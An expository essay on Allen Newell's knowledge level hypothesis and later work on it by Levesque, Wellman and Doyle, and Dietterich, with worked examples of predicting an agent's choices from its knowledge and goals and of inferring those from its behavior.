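# The Knowledge Level: Ascribing Knowledge to a System from Its Goals and Behavior

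## Newell's proposal: knowledge described apart from the symbols that hold it

The knowledge level is a way of describing a person, an animal or a machine by what it knows and what it wants. At this level, we predict behavior by assuming that the system will use its knowledge to get what it wants, without describing how it stores or processes that knowledge. People routinely do this with one another. A driver who learns that her neighbor knows about cars expects him to find out why hers won't start, without needing a theory of how his memory works.

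The American computer scientist Allen Newell, who shared the 1975 Turing Award with Herbert Simon, turned this habit into a technical proposal. In *The Knowledge Level*, he put descriptions of a system by its knowledge and goals in the same series as engineers' descriptions of circuits and programs. He delivered the paper at Stanford on 19 August 1980 as the first presidential address of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, and published it in *AI Magazine* in 1981 and in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1982. In *The Knowledge Level – The First Twenty Years*, Basden (2001) counted 328 citations by May 2001, more than for any of Newell's other papers, and remarked that people had mostly adopted the idea without examining it.

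### The muddle over representation

In 1980, AI researchers used "representation" in an almost technical sense, to mean the data structures in which a program holds a problem or facts about the world, together with the operations that read and write them. They used "knowledge" more loosely, for whatever a representation has. Newell wondered whether "knowledge" served any purpose as a term or whether "data structure" could replace it.

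Newell thought the field was confused about representation, and his best evidence is a puzzle about a checkerboard with two opposite corners cut off. The task is to prove that 31 dominoes, each covering two neighboring squares, cannot cover the 62 squares that remain. A program that represents the puzzle as all the ways of laying down dominoes faces a hopeless search. A program that represents only how many squares of each color remain can prove it in a line, because opposite corners have the same color, which leaves 30 squares of one color and 32 of the other, while every domino covers one of each. Nobody could say how a program might find the better representation by itself. Researchers concluded that inventing representations must take some new kind of intelligence, and Newell objected that they were treating representation as a homunculus, the little man inside the head who does the real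 thinking.

The field had also quarreled about logic. In 1965 Alan Robinson published resolution, a method by which a machine could prove theorems in first-order logic (the standard formal language of "all", "some", "and", "not"). For a while people believed they had a general reasoning engine. Within about five years it was clear that the engine could neither prove theorems that people find hard nor plan for robots. Many concluded that logic is bad for AI. And when Ron Brachman and Brian Smith sent knowledge representation researchers a long questionnaire, the 80 or so replies showed no consensus on any substantive question.

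Newell thought all of this work left out one question: what does a system have when it has knowledge?

### What counts as a level

His answer depends on the everyday engineering practice of describing the same computer at several levels. At the circuit level, it is a network of parts with voltages across them and currents through them. At the logic level, the voltages count as bits, and strings of bits move between registers, the small stores inside the processor. At the program level, which Newell also calls the symbol level, the machine works on expressions such as names, lists and formulas. Newell and Simon (1976) had already defined the terms for this level in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. Symbols are physical patterns, expressions are structures built out of symbols, and processes create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the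 expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object.

Each of these levels has a medium that the system processes, components that do the processing, laws for putting components together, and laws of behavior that determine what the whole will do, given its parts and their arrangement. Each level can be described without reference to the others, so a programmer can spend a career without knowing how the circuits work. Yet an engineer can always define the terms of one level using those of the level below, and the two accounts have to agree.

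For Newell a level is more than a convenient abstraction, and his argument for this is a decent one. Anyone can ignore how a thing looks and consider only its mass, and that works for every object there is. Nobody can take an arbitrary electronic circuit and describe it as a logic circuit. Most circuits have no such description, so when one does, that is a fact about the circuit. He concluded that the levels "really exist, as much as anything exists", and he held to this. Basden quotes him complaining, ten years later, that no one had taken seriously the idea that the knowledge level was not an invention. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" is otherwise very close, leaves the level in the eye of whoever adopts the stance.)

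The proposal, which Newell named the knowledge level hypothesis, is that one more such level sits immediately above the symbol level, with knowledge as its medium and a principle of rationality as its law of behavior. He offered it as a scientific claim that could turn out anywhere from slightly askew to dead wrong. Beside two of the familiar levels it looks like this:

| | Register-transfer level | Symbol level | Knowledge level |
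|---|---|---|---|
| System | digital system | computer | agent |
| Medium | strings of bits | symbols, expressions | knowledge |
| Components | registers, functional units | memories, operations | body, actions, goals |
| Laws of composition | transfer paths | designation, association | none |
| Law of behavior | logical operations | sequential interpretation | principle of rationality |

### The agent and its one law

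Newell calls a system described at this level an agent, and an agent has only a body, knowledge and goals. It acts on its surroundings with its body, which can be arbitrarily complicated but which Newell treats simply as a set of actions the agent can perform. The agent retains everything it knows, and there is no limit on how much it can know. The question of how it encodes its knowledge doesn't arise, because encoding belongs to the symbol level. A goal is also a piece of knowledge, which Newell distinguishes from the rest because it is knowledge of a state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about.

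According to the principle of rationality, if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

The principle of rationality is the only law of behavior at the knowledge level, and it is unlike the laws of the levels below. A program's behavior comes from many small components, each acting on its own input, and arranging them differently changes the behavior. An agent at the knowledge level has no such structure, so two agents with the same body differ only in their knowledge and goals. Newell gives no mechanism by which knowledge and goals produce a choice. He compares the principle to global laws in physics, such as Fermat's principle that light takes the path of least time, which physicists can use without following the light from point to point. He notes that the comparison is loose, because Fermat's principle picks out a best path, while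 the principle of rationality includes no notion of "best" and only connects actions to the goals they are known to serve. Newell added rules for cases where several actions or goals compete, but he acknowledged that even with these rules, whole ranges of behavior cannot be described at this level, a limitation he called radical incompleteness.

### Knowledge as whatever makes the prediction work

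Newell defines knowledge as "whatever can be ascribed to an agent" such that an observer can compute the agent's behavior from the principle of rationality.

Suppose a man who wants coffee turns left at the corner every morning. An observer can derive this turn by ascribing to him the goal of getting coffee and the knowledge that there is a café to the left. If the café shut down last night and he still turns left this morning, the same goal and knowledge explain the turn. In Newell's sense, the man knows that there is a café to the left even though it is no longer there.

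Philosophers would refuse to call that knowledge. They traditionally define knowledge as justified true belief, and the man's belief is no longer true. It may not have been justified either, if he got it from a stranger who was guessing. Newell's definition requires neither truth nor justification. He says that AI takes all knowledge to be fallible, that a philosopher would therefore see AI as dealing only in belief, and that his theory does not address philosophers' concern with certainty. The drawback is that when an observer reports, in Newell's sense, that an inspector knows a bridge is safe, the report describes how the inspector will act but doesn't establish that the bridge is safe.

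Newell's definition includes an observer who ascribes knowledge to the agent. In his account, that knowledge is mostly about a world the observer can also see, so the observer can predict what the agent will do by taking on its goals, looking at the same surroundings, and working out what to do. The observer uses their own thinking instead of building a model of how the agent thinks. Newell assumes here that something inside a system can come to be about the world, and he leaves the explanation to the symbol level and the levels below.

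### The table that nobody could write down

The man with the café has something in his head that makes him turn left, and it would be natural to call that the knowledge. At the other levels, things are made of what is at the level below. A symbolic expression is a string of bits that the machine uses in a special way, and a bit is a range of voltages.

Newell argues that knowledge is different from the symbols that hold it. Knowledge is about the world, and it counts as knowledge because the agent can use it to select actions. The smallest piece of knowledge therefore pairs a goal and a situation with an action. If a stored structure were itself the agent's knowledge, it would have to be a giant table with an entry for every goal and every situation the agent can tell apart. Newell then takes a chess position and starts to list what a good player might find in it that bears on winning, such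 as whether the queen can take the pawn now or on the next move, and what happens if the bishop moves or the rook ever leaves. The list has no natural end, so the table would have to be infinite. No physical thing can be an infinite table, so the agent must produce the entries as it needs them by running processes on a finite structure. Its knowledge is everything those processes could in principle produce, and it is never all present at once.

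Newell himself raises the objection that the agent is finite, so its knowledge can't be unbounded, and that a chess position is finite too. He replies that an outside observer cannot state a bound on what the agent will find in the position. Somebody with a model of the agent's processing might be able to, but the knowledge level leaves processing out. The observer estimates what the agent might know by asking what he could find out himself, and he can't say in advance how much that will be.

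The reply is weaker than the claim it defends, because a bound may exist even if an observer cannot name one. In chess, a bound is easy to name. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^64 arrangements, about 2 × 10^71, and a modest factor more for whose turn it is and similar details. For the single goal of winning, a table with one move for each of these would hold every choice a player ever has to make. No one could build the table, but it is finite. A finite table also exists for any machine with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed range of inputs. Newell has shown only that the table has no limit *as seen by someone who does not know the machinery*, and in one place he says so, writing that the potential is unbounded "when the details of processing are unknown". In a footnote he also grants that agents with finite knowledge are possible,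 and adds that they would be extraordinarily limited.

The argument therefore can't rest on infinity alone, but two other points hold for finite systems, including those small enough to write out completely. A table selects no actions without something to look things up in it; Newell calls a data structure by itself "impotent". And quite different structures can lead to exactly the same selections, so the knowledge can't be identical with any one of them.

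### Three ways to add

Consider three machines that add two-digit numbers, 10 to 99.

One program stores a table with a row for every pair of two-digit numbers, 90 × 90 = 8,100 rows, and finds each answer with a single lookup. Another uses the method taught in school. It stores the 100 sums of single digits and works column by column. For 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down 5, carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 85. The last is a small neural network, a program whose behavior comes from numerical weights adjusted by training on examples. Say it has 40 input units (ten for each of the four digits), 100 units in the middle and 30 output units (ten for each digit of the answer). That makes 40 × 100 + 100 × 30 = 7,000 weights, so every answer takes about 7,000 multiplications. Suppose that after training it gets all 8,100 pairs right.

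If each machine has the goal of stating the sum, all three select the same action in every one of the 8,100 situations. An observer who ascribes knowledge in order to predict their actions will therefore say that each machine knows the sum of any two two-digit numbers. The table's rows don't resemble the carrying rule, and the 7,000 weights need not resemble either, so the knowledge can't be a structure that the machines share. The observer could tell the machines apart by timing them or looking inside, but doesn't need to do either to predict their answers.

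The machines' knowledge can be called the same only for the goals and situations in which the observer has compared them. For 100 + 5, the table has no row and the network has no input units for the third digit, but the school rule gives 105, provided the program that applies it continues to the next column. An observer who cares about three-digit numbers must therefore ascribe more knowledge to the rule machine than to the others. Knowledge also depends on the machine's processes as well as on what it stores. If the table stays the same but the lookup is replaced with a process that scans the answers for 85, the machine serves a new goal, finding two numbers that add up to 85.

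### Representation as knowledge plus access

The three adders have the same knowledge but differ in how they access it, a distinction Newell summarizes as "Representation = Knowledge + Access". A representation is a symbol-level structure, together with the processes that read it, that makes a body of knowledge available for choosing actions. Access takes time and memory, and a representation can make some parts of the knowledge easier to reach than others. Newell calls this pattern of demands a "profile". The table uses a lot of storage and almost no time, the rule uses almost no storage and a lot of time, and the network uses the same amount of each for every sum.

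On Newell's account, knowledge "can never be actually in hand", so the plus sign can mislead by suggesting that one could remove the access from a representation and be left with the knowledge. The slogan is more useful for diagnosing failures. When a program does not do something, it may lack the knowledge or it may be unable to get the knowledge out in time, a distinction Newell found already present in how programmers talk. A programmer who says that a chess program can't avoid a tie because it doesn't know about repetition of positions means that no amount of further processing, with its current processes and data, would make it select the saving move, so someone has to add something. If the program has the knowledge but takes too long to get it out, a faster machine or a better arrangement of the data is enough.

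Separating knowledge from its representation makes the checkerboard puzzle less mysterious. Both representations of the board contain enough to establish that the dominoes won't fit, but reaching that conclusion takes little work by counting colors and an enormous amount by listing layouts. With this distinction, there is no longer a reason to suspect some separate faculty of intelligence inside the representation. Finding the easier representation is still hard, and Newell's theory doesn't supply a method for it. He says that how to create representations with given properties is a matter for a theory of the symbol level.

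The same distinction applies to the dispute over logic. Resolution failed as a way for a machine to get at its knowledge quickly, but Newell thought logic was still the right tool for a scientist who wants to state exactly what a machine knows, whatever format the machine itself might use. He once put this in public to John McCarthy, the leading advocate of logic in AI. McCarthy, who wanted logic for the reasoning as well, "denied it flat out". Newell takes the claim that an agent knows a set of logical sentences to mean that it knows everything that follows from them. No person does, and he accepted this discrepancy as part of using an approximation.

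### Knowledge bases that one can only tell and ask

Newell's address contains no formal system. Hector Levesque was one of the people who built one, and the idea behind his is easiest to see in *Krypton*, a program he had helped design a little earlier. Brachman, Fikes and Levesque (1983) were unhappy with the knowledge representation systems of the day, which stored descriptions of things as nodes in a network and let users look at it. A user who wants to know how many kinds of rock there are will count the nodes directly below "rock". That count is meaningless because the nodes may include "large gray igneous rock", added because somebody once needed the phrase, alongside "igneous rock" and "sedimentary rock", and nothing in the structure marks the difference.

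Their remedy was to hide the network. A user of Krypton can do two kinds of thing to the knowledge base, the program's store of facts. For statements about the world the operations have these forms:

- Tell: knowledge base × sentence → knowledge base
- Ask: knowledge base × sentence → yes, no or unknown

Telling a knowledge base a sentence changes it so that its theory of the world implies that sentence. Asking it about a sentence returns a verdict based on everything it has been told so far. Its designers can change the underlying structures as long as the answers stay the same.

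One of their examples shows how different this is from looking things up. The user has told the system that every animal Jones owns is a cow and that at least one of them got out into the field. It follows that there is a cow in the field, but no record in the system stands for that cow, and nobody knows which cow it is. A program that searched its records for a cow in the field would find none.

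Levesque (1984), in *Foundations of a Functional Approach to Knowledge Representation*, gave this a general and formal treatment. He characterized a knowledge base entirely by what one can ask it and tell it, without mentioning its structures. He started with a system that takes questions and facts in first-order logic, then extended the language so that sentences can refer to what the knowledge base knows as well as to the world. The extension matters when knowledge is incomplete. For example, a knowledge base may know that Mary has a teacher without knowing who the teacher is. It then answers yes to "Does Mary have a teacher?" and no to "Is there anyone whom you know to be Mary's teacher?", a question that plain first-order logic cannot express.

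Levesque's main technical result is that ordinary first-order sentences can still represent what a knowledge base knows, whatever a user tells it in the richer language. Suppose a knowledge base knows of exactly two students, Ann and Bob, and a user tells it that anyone it does not know to be a student is a visitor. That sentence is partly about the knowledge base. But at that moment the people it knows to be students are Ann and Bob, so it can store "everyone other than Ann and Bob is a visitor", which is only about people. This is the relation Newell wanted between his two levels. Levesque specifies what the system knows without referring to any structure, then proves that some structure can represent that knowledge.

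Levesque got this precision by leaving out goals. He and Gerhard Lakemeyer later developed the approach in a book, and Motta (2002) points out in a review of it, *The logic of knowledge bases*, that their knowledge base is a body of knowledge that serves any task, whereas Newell's agent has both knowledge and goals. (Motta also found it disconcerting that their agents can "know" what is false, a point on which they side with Newell against the philosophers.) Without goals, the principle of rationality can't be applied, so one can predict what such a system will answer but not what else it will do. But an observer doesn't have to infer what the knowledge base knows. Anyone can ask it in a language whose meaning is fixed, and the answer depends only on its knowledge. Newell's observer can't do this. He can put a question to a person, but the reply is another action, so it depends on what the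 person wants as well as on what the person knows.

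## Predicting behavior from knowledge and goals

An observer usually has to infer an agent's goals and knowledge from its past behavior. Suppose he has already done this and got it right. He can then predict what the agent will do next in five steps:

1. List the actions the agent can perform.
2. State its goals.
3. State what it knows about where each action leads.
4. Find the actions that the principle of rationality leaves open, which Newell calls the selected set.
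5. Predict only what that set determines.

This procedure follows from Newell's unusual use of the word "select", though he doesn't spell it out. He uses "select" to mean adding an action to a set of candidates, not taking the action, as in ordinary English. If only one candidate remains after the observer has applied every rule, the agent will take that action. If several remain, the agent will take one of them, but the observer can't predict which.

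### A trip across town

A woman has to get across town. She wants to arrive within 30 minutes and to spend at most $5, and she knows these times and fares:

| | Minutes | Fare | Within 30 minutes? | At most $5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 12 | $14 | yes | no |
| Bus | 25 | $3 | yes | yes |
| Tram | 28 | $4 | yes | yes |
| Walk | 50 | free | no | yes |

The taxi, the bus and the tram all get her there in time. Under Newell's rule of the equipotence of acceptable actions, if two actions both lead to a goal, the agent selects both. The taxi takes 12 minutes and the tram takes 28, but her goal was to arrive within 30 minutes, so the taxi is no better for that purpose.

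The bus, the tram and walking all keep her within $5. Newell adds a rule he calls the preference for joint goal satisfaction, under which an agent whose two goals have different sets of selected actions selects only the actions in both sets. That leaves the bus and the tram. The observer can predict that she won't take a taxi or walk, but he has no basis for predicting which of the other two she will take. If he predicts the bus because he would take it himself, he is relying on a goal that he hasn't ascribed to her.

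Newell points out that people also have general goals, such as minimizing cost or effort, which often narrow the choice when their particular goals allow several actions. If she also wants to spend as little as possible, the bus is the only action left. But this works only if the goal means the least cost among the actions that serve her other goals. Walking is the cheapest of the four options, so if the observer works out the set for "least cost" separately, as he did for the other goals, it contains only walking. Walking isn't in the set with the bus and the tram, so no action satisfies all her goals. Newell seems to intend the first reading, since he uses general goals to select from a set of otherwise equal actions, but his rule as stated treats all goals alike.

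As with the man whose café had closed, the table has to contain what she knows, whether or not it is true. If she believes that the bus takes 40 minutes, the observer should predict that she will take the tram. If the tram drivers are on strike and she hasn't heard, he should still predict that she will set off for the tram stop. Newell says that an agent can take only physically possible actions, but that physical limits affect which action it selects only if it knows about them.

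### Conflicting goals and uncertain outcomes

Now suppose she has only 20 minutes. Only the taxi will get her there in time, and it costs $14. No action serves both goals, so her knowledge and goals aren't enough to predict what she will do.

Newell's remedy is to let the agent have preferences among its goals that don't come from knowing how each goal serves some larger one. Suppose a woman wants to arrive on time and to spend little, and a taxi would get her there on time. If she will lose a $60 theater ticket by arriving late, and she wants to spend little in order to keep her money, no such preference is needed, because she knows that paying for the taxi leaves her with more money. If she simply hates being late, the observer has to add that as a preference to predict that she will take the taxi.

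If she cares more about the $5, the bus, the tram and walking all remain options, even though the bus would make her 5 minutes late and walking 30. Once the observer drops the goal of arriving on time, his description includes nothing about how late she would be. He could add the goal of minimizing her lateness, but then he is adding goals to get the answer he already expects.

Another difficulty is that Newell's principle is about actions that lead to a goal, and it's often unclear whether an action will. Suppose she has 30 minutes again, but the bus takes 25 minutes nine times in ten and 45 minutes the tenth time, while the tram always takes 28. Newell mentions two ways to extend the principle to such cases. An agent can calculate expected values, weighting each outcome by its probability, or minimize its maximum loss, comparing the worst outcome of each action.

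Suppose arriving on time is worth $8 to her. The bus then has an expected value of 0.9 × $8 − $3 = $4.20, and the tram is worth $8 − $4 = $4.00, so she takes the bus if she maximizes expected value. At worst, the bus makes her late and she loses $3, while the tram guarantees her a gain of $4, so she takes the tram if she minimizes her maximum loss. If arriving on time were worth more than $10 to her, she would also take the tram to maximize expected value. To predict her choice, the observer now needs to know the odds she believes in, how much she values being on time, and how she handles risk.

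### The lady or the tiger

Game theorists, economists and decision theorists had already worked out these extensions in detail, and Newell did not claim to have invented them. He thinks no principle guarantees that adding enough of them will always leave the observer with a single action. An agent's knowledge may fail to determine which actions lead to its goals, and it may be that no amount of further knowledge would determine what it does.

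Newell illustrates this with Frank Stockton's 1882 short story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king tries accused men by having them open one of two identical doors. One hides a hungry tiger, and the other hides a lady whom the man must marry immediately. The king sends his daughter's lover to the arena. She learns which door is which, and that the lady is a woman she hates and suspects of flirting with him. He looks up at her, she moves her hand to the right, and he opens the door on the right. Stockton ends by asking the reader whether the lady or the tiger came out.

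The five steps are easy to apply to the princess. She can point to either door, and she knows what is behind each. She wants her lover to live, and she wants her rival not to have him. Pointing to the lady's door serves the first goal and pointing to the tiger's door serves the second, but no action serves both. More information about the doors wouldn't help her choose or help the observer predict her choice. Newell writes that "the dilemma belongs to the princess" and isn't a fault in the scientist's concept of the knowledge level. She did resolve it, but that doesn't mean anyone can describe how in terms of her knowledge and goals.

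Stockton does hint at which door the princess chose. The princess had often imagined the tiger with horror, but she had imagined her lover's joy at the other door much more often, so some readers will guess that she chose the tiger. But how often she has a thought is a fact about how her mind works, so it doesn't belong in a list of what she knows and wants.

Stockton's story doesn't prove Newell's point, because readers would be just as puzzled if the princess had a settled preference that Stockton didn't reveal. Newell needs only the weaker claim that nothing guarantees she had one. That claim seems right, since people often find out which of two things matters more to them only when they have to choose.

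This is the main support for Newell's admission that the knowledge level is radically incomplete. He chose the word "radical" because he thought the failures went beyond a few odd cases, and he left what the knowledge level couldn't predict to the symbol level.

Basden finds it puzzling that a machine's knowledge and goals don't determine its behavior when the levels below are deterministic. He lists genuine freedom as a possible explanation, but two simple programs are enough to explain the indeterminacy. Both have the traveler's original goals and her table. One checks the options in alphabetical order and takes the first that serves both goals, which is the bus. The other checks them in reverse order and takes the tram. Each program makes the same choice every day, and anyone who reads its code can predict that choice. An observer at the knowledge level describes both programs the same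 way, because the description leaves out the order in which they check the options.

Basden's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that Newell's knowledge level has gaps, although a level is supposed to describe a system completely without relying on lower levels. Newell later allowed for this by calling a level "weak" if considerations from lower levels help determine behavior. Basden reports that very few people who use the knowledge level have found this part of the theory useful.

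### What a decision theorist would answer

Newell knew of formal systems that always yield a choice. If the agent has a complete ranking of everything that could happen, some available option always ranks highest, or a few tie. He rejects this approach in a footnote, saying it "actually abandons the enterprise", because the ranking specifies the agent's choices directly and it no longer matters what the agent knows about how actions lead to goals. If the observer describes the traveler as taking the bus when she has 30 minutes and the taxi when she has 20, he can predict both trips, but only by looking up her choices in a list.

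A decision theorist would reply that this gets the ranking wrong. The agent ranks outcomes, such as arriving 5 minutes late with $3 spent, and she still needs knowledge to get from outcomes to actions. The AI researchers Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, write this step out. If ρ(π) is the outcome of carrying out plan π, then

π is at least as good as π′ exactly when ρ(π) is at least as good as ρ(π′).

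When outcomes are uncertain, each plan has a probability distribution over outcomes instead of a single outcome. The function ρ represents what Newell calls the agent's knowledge. If the traveler hears that the bus is on a detour, she still ranks outcomes the same way, but ρ(bus) is now a later arrival, so the prediction may change, as it may under Newell's principle when an agent's knowledge changes.

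A formula can also replace a written list as the ranking. Suppose she counts each option's cost as the fare plus *p* dollars for every minute she is late. With 20 minutes available, the taxi costs her $14, the bus 3 + 5*p*, the tram 4 + 8*p* and walking 30*p*. If *p* is below 12 cents, she walks. Between 12 cents and $2.20 she takes the bus, and above $2.20 she takes the taxi. An observer who knows *p* can therefore predict her choice in this case, which he could not do from her two goals alone.

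Wellman and Doyle define a goal as a condition that the agent prefers to its opposite, other things being equal. They need the qualification because a hungry monkey that wants bananas doesn't prefer every outcome with bananas to every outcome without them. It might get them only after a very long time, or slip on a peel on the way. A set of goals therefore ranks one outcome at least as high as another only if it satisfies every goal that the other satisfies and the two are alike in all other respects. With 20 minutes available, the taxi meets the goal about time and the bus meets the goal about money, so her goals don't rank them.

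Wellman and Doyle also prove that, if every combination of the relevant features is possible, goals settle only those comparisons on which all the rankings compatible with them agree. For example, a traveler whose *p* is $1 and another whose *p* is $3 can both want to arrive on time and spend at most $5. With 20 minutes to spare, one takes the bus and the other takes the taxi. The proof shows formally that Newell was right that goals are incomplete, but Wellman and Doyle locate the gap in goals, not in preferences.

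With 30 minutes available, the bus serves both of the traveler's goals and the taxi serves only one, so Newell's observer rules out the taxi. But the taxi is also 13 minutes quicker and picks her up at her door, so even this easy prediction assumes that the observer has listed everything she cares about that bears on the trip. People rarely supply such a list. Doyle and Thomason (1999), in *Background to Qualitative Decision Theory*, describe a man who tells a planning expert that he wants to retire at 60. His remark expresses only part of a mix of preferences and beliefs that includes worries about his health, and a good advisor would be willing to challenge it. They add that traditional decision theory has no formal way to express a goal like his, which is a problem because goals are what people actually state.

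I think the decision theorist is right on the narrow point that knowledge still matters when the ranking of outcomes is complete. But the observer still has to find *p*. If he infers it from seeing her choose the taxi when she has 20 minutes, and then predicts the same choice in the same situation, Newell's complaint is fair. If he infers it from other trips and it correctly predicts this one, the complaint fails. Decision theory also assumes that the ranking is complete. This implies that the princess preferred one outcome to the other or was indifferent between them, but an observer who doesn't know which can't predict her choice any better than before.

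Wellman and Doyle want to keep goals because they make choosing less work. An agent that only needs to satisfy its goals can stop searching as soon as it finds an action that does. The traveler can check the bus, see that it meets both conditions, and take it without looking up the tram.

### Solving the agent's problem

In the travel example, the observer could list everything the woman needed to know in a four-row table. He can't do this for a chess player or a taxi driver, so he takes on the agent's goals, solves its problem himself, and reports the solution as a prediction instead of acting on it.

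An observer can predict the answer of any of the three adding machines by doing the sum. Young and West, in *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, describe Newell's theory as leaving out details that are irrelevant to predicting behavior, and they conclude that the reality of the knowledge level depends on the context. How a machine adds is irrelevant to predicting its answer, but not to predicting how long it will take.

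Newell thinks the observer needs only one general ability for this: to keep the supposed goals separate from his own and treat the resulting actions as things to describe. He adds that this isn't trivial, and mentions the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's early work on egocentrism, young children's difficulty in taking another person's point of view.

Because the observer relies on his own thinking, his prediction depends partly on his own abilities. Newell more or less says so in what he calls the fundamental principle of the observer: ascribing to an agent the knowledge in a structure, such as a text or a map, means ascribing whatever the observer can know from it. If the traveler has a timetable, the observer credits her with everything he himself can learn from it.

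Suppose the timetable shows that she could take the tram for 10 minutes and then a bus for 9, for $5 in all. She has 20 minutes, so this route would serve both goals after all. An observer who plans bus routes for a living predicts that she'll take it, but she doesn't notice it and takes a taxi. He has ascribed to her a conclusion that she could have reached from what she had read but didn't, perhaps because she was in a hurry.

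If the roles are reversed, so that she plans the routes and he misses the connection, he finds no action that serves both goals and wrongly concludes that she faces a conflict. An empty selected set may therefore mean that the agent's goals are incompatible, or only that the observer hasn't found the action that serves them both. He can't tell which from his own reasoning. Even his initial list of actions was limited to those he could think of.

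The two errors aren't equally easy to fix. An observer who is more able than the agent can ask himself what she is likely to overlook, but a less able observer can't correct for moves he is unable to think of. A casual chess player who predicts a grandmaster's moves by asking what he would play himself will predict a casual player's moves. He can still predict that she will win, without predicting her moves, because he can ascribe to her the knowledge of how to win without having it himself. For many purposes, whether she will reach her goal is what he wanted to know.

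To predict what people will do, Newell advises adding a few assumptions about how they process information to the knowledge-level description, as everybody does in daily life. We allow for forgetting, we don't assume that people have thought through every consequence of what they know, and we expect less of them when they are rushed or stressed. He thinks these mixed models are often better than pure knowledge-level ones, though they are untidy and not reliable everywhere. He also says they still rely mainly on the observer using himself as a simulator. To guess what a hurried person will miss, the observer imagines being hurried and asks what he would miss. This works well enough for people who resemble him, but much less well for an agent that overlooks different things.

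## Inferring what a system knows from what it does

The observer who predicted the traveler's trip already had a list of what she knew and wanted. Usually an observer has to infer these things from what the traveler does.

Thomas Dietterich, in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, describes this inference as applying Newell's principle of rationality in reverse. The observer starts from an action and looks for knowledge and goals that would lead a rational agent to take it. Dietterich wanted a way to classify learning programs, but the procedure applies to any system that acts.

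### Garfield and the refrigerator

Dietterich's agent is Garfield, the cat who loves lasagna. An observer who knows nothing about what goes on in Garfield's head watches him walk to the refrigerator, open it, take out a plate of lasagna, a meat loaf and a carton of milk, and consume all of it.

He then looks for knowledge and goals that would make this sensible. He settles on the goal of eating large amounts of food, the knowledge that everything in the refrigerator is food, and the knowledge of how to walk there, open the door and eat.

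Finally, the observer predicts that Garfield will raid the refrigerator again when he is hungry, which anyone could have guessed from the first raid. He also predicts that Garfield will cross a room to reach a plate of lasagna he has noticed, although the observer has never seen him do anything like it. A record of Garfield's past behavior alone would not have produced that second prediction.

Dietterich names three problems that the observer has to solve along the way, and he thinks Newell's solution to each is only approximate.

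An observer can infer what Garfield knows from his behavior without looking for the knowledge inside him, but many explanations fit the same behavior. When Garfield raids the refrigerator, perhaps he wants to weigh as much as possible and eats whether or not he is hungry. Perhaps he believes that the refrigerator is about to explode and that he can prevent this only by eating what is in it. Either explanation would make the raid rational. Dietterich rejects both because they conflict with what we as observers already know, so the ascription depends partly on the observer's own opinions.

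The observer can't predict anything from "Garfield knows that lasagna is food" until somebody or something works out what follows from it. Newell's observer does this in his own head. Dietterich suggests that a program could do it, for example STRIPS, an early planner that takes a goal and a list of actions and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. He calls whatever does this work the modelling system. STRIPS can't construct some plans, and it can get caught in infinite loops. Garfield's failings are probably different. So when a prediction fails, the observer may have ascribed the wrong knowledge, or he may have ascribed the right knowledge but used a modelling system that is a poor model of Garfield.

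The remaining problem is what the agent learns from new inputs. When Garfield looks across the room, the observer ascribes to him whatever the modelling system would learn by looking at the same thing. This seems safe for the lasagna, because Garfield recognized lasagna in the refrigerator and the thing across the room looks like lasagna to us. It is less safe if the plate has been out for a week, because a person would see that the food is spoiled, while Garfield may still see it as something to eat.

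(Dietterich adds that a short stretch of behavior usually understates what a system knows, and he defines a version of the knowledge level that gives the system unlimited computation.)

### Why the ascribed knowledge never contradicts itself

Suppose Garfield believes that every refrigerator contains food, and also believes that unplugged refrigerators contain none. He comes across an unplugged refrigerator. An observer who knows both beliefs can't predict what he will do, because each belief supports a different action.

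An observer who infers beliefs from actions doesn't have this problem. If Garfield opens the door, the observer ascribes to him the belief that there is food inside, and if he walks on, the belief that there is none. Only one of the two beliefs led to the action, so the observer ascribes only that one.

An observer misses conflicts between goals in the same way. Someone who saw only Stockton's princess move her hand to the right, and later learned what was behind that door, would ascribe to her one goal and no dilemma. The observer also has no reason to ascribe knowledge of options the agent didn't take. The man who turns left for coffee may or may not know of a second café to the right, and his left turn makes sense either way.

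Dietterich concludes that ascribed knowledge is always consistent. He grants in a footnote that an observer could ascribe contradictory knowledge, but the principle of rationality would then no longer lead to the behavior that the ascription was supposed to explain. Because this consistency comes from the method, it is not evidence that the system is internally consistent. The ascription's fit with the behavior that prompted it is not evidence for the ascription either, because the observer chose the knowledge and goals to fit that behavior. Only behavior he did not use in choosing them can support his choice.

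### Two shops

Garfield's exploding refrigerator is easy to dismiss. The harder cases are those in which two explanations are about equally sensible.

A woman walks past a near shop and goes to a far one. Both sell bread, but only the far one sells fish. She may know that the near shop is closed, or she may want fish. Before she set out, the observer thought there was a 0.2 probability that she knew of the closure, 0.7 that she wanted bread and 0.3 that she wanted fish, and he treated what she knows and what she wants as independent. He puts the chance that she walks past the near shop at 0.9 if she has either reason and 0.1 if she has neither, since people sometimes walk past a shop for no reason he can see.

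That gives four possibilities. To find how probable each is after she walks past, he multiplies its earlier probability by the chance that she would walk past if it were true:

| Knows of the closure? | Wants | Probability before | Chance of walking past | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | bread | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.126 |
| yes | fish | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.054 |
| no | bread | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.056 |
| no | fish | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.216 |

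The products add up to 0.452, and the two rows in which she knows add up to 0.180. So the probability that she knows is 0.180 / 0.452, or about 0.40, twice what it was before.

A friend of hers then mentions that she is out buying bread. Only the two bread rows remain, and the probability that she knows becomes 0.126 / 0.182, about 0.69. If the friend says fish instead, the probability is 0.054 / 0.270, or 0.2, its starting value. A woman who wants fish would have walked past the near shop whether or not she knew, so the walk is no evidence of what she knows. The observer has seen the same walk in both cases, so how much knowledge he should ascribe to her depends on which goal he ascribes.

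If nothing else changes, watching her longer won't settle whether she knows. Suppose she walks past the near shop every day for a month, with the same knowledge and goal each day. The third row drops out, because she is very unlikely to walk past thirty times in a row for no reason. The other three rows all give walking past a probability of 0.9 each day, so they keep their original proportions, and the probability that she knows levels off at 0.20 / 0.44, or about 0.45.

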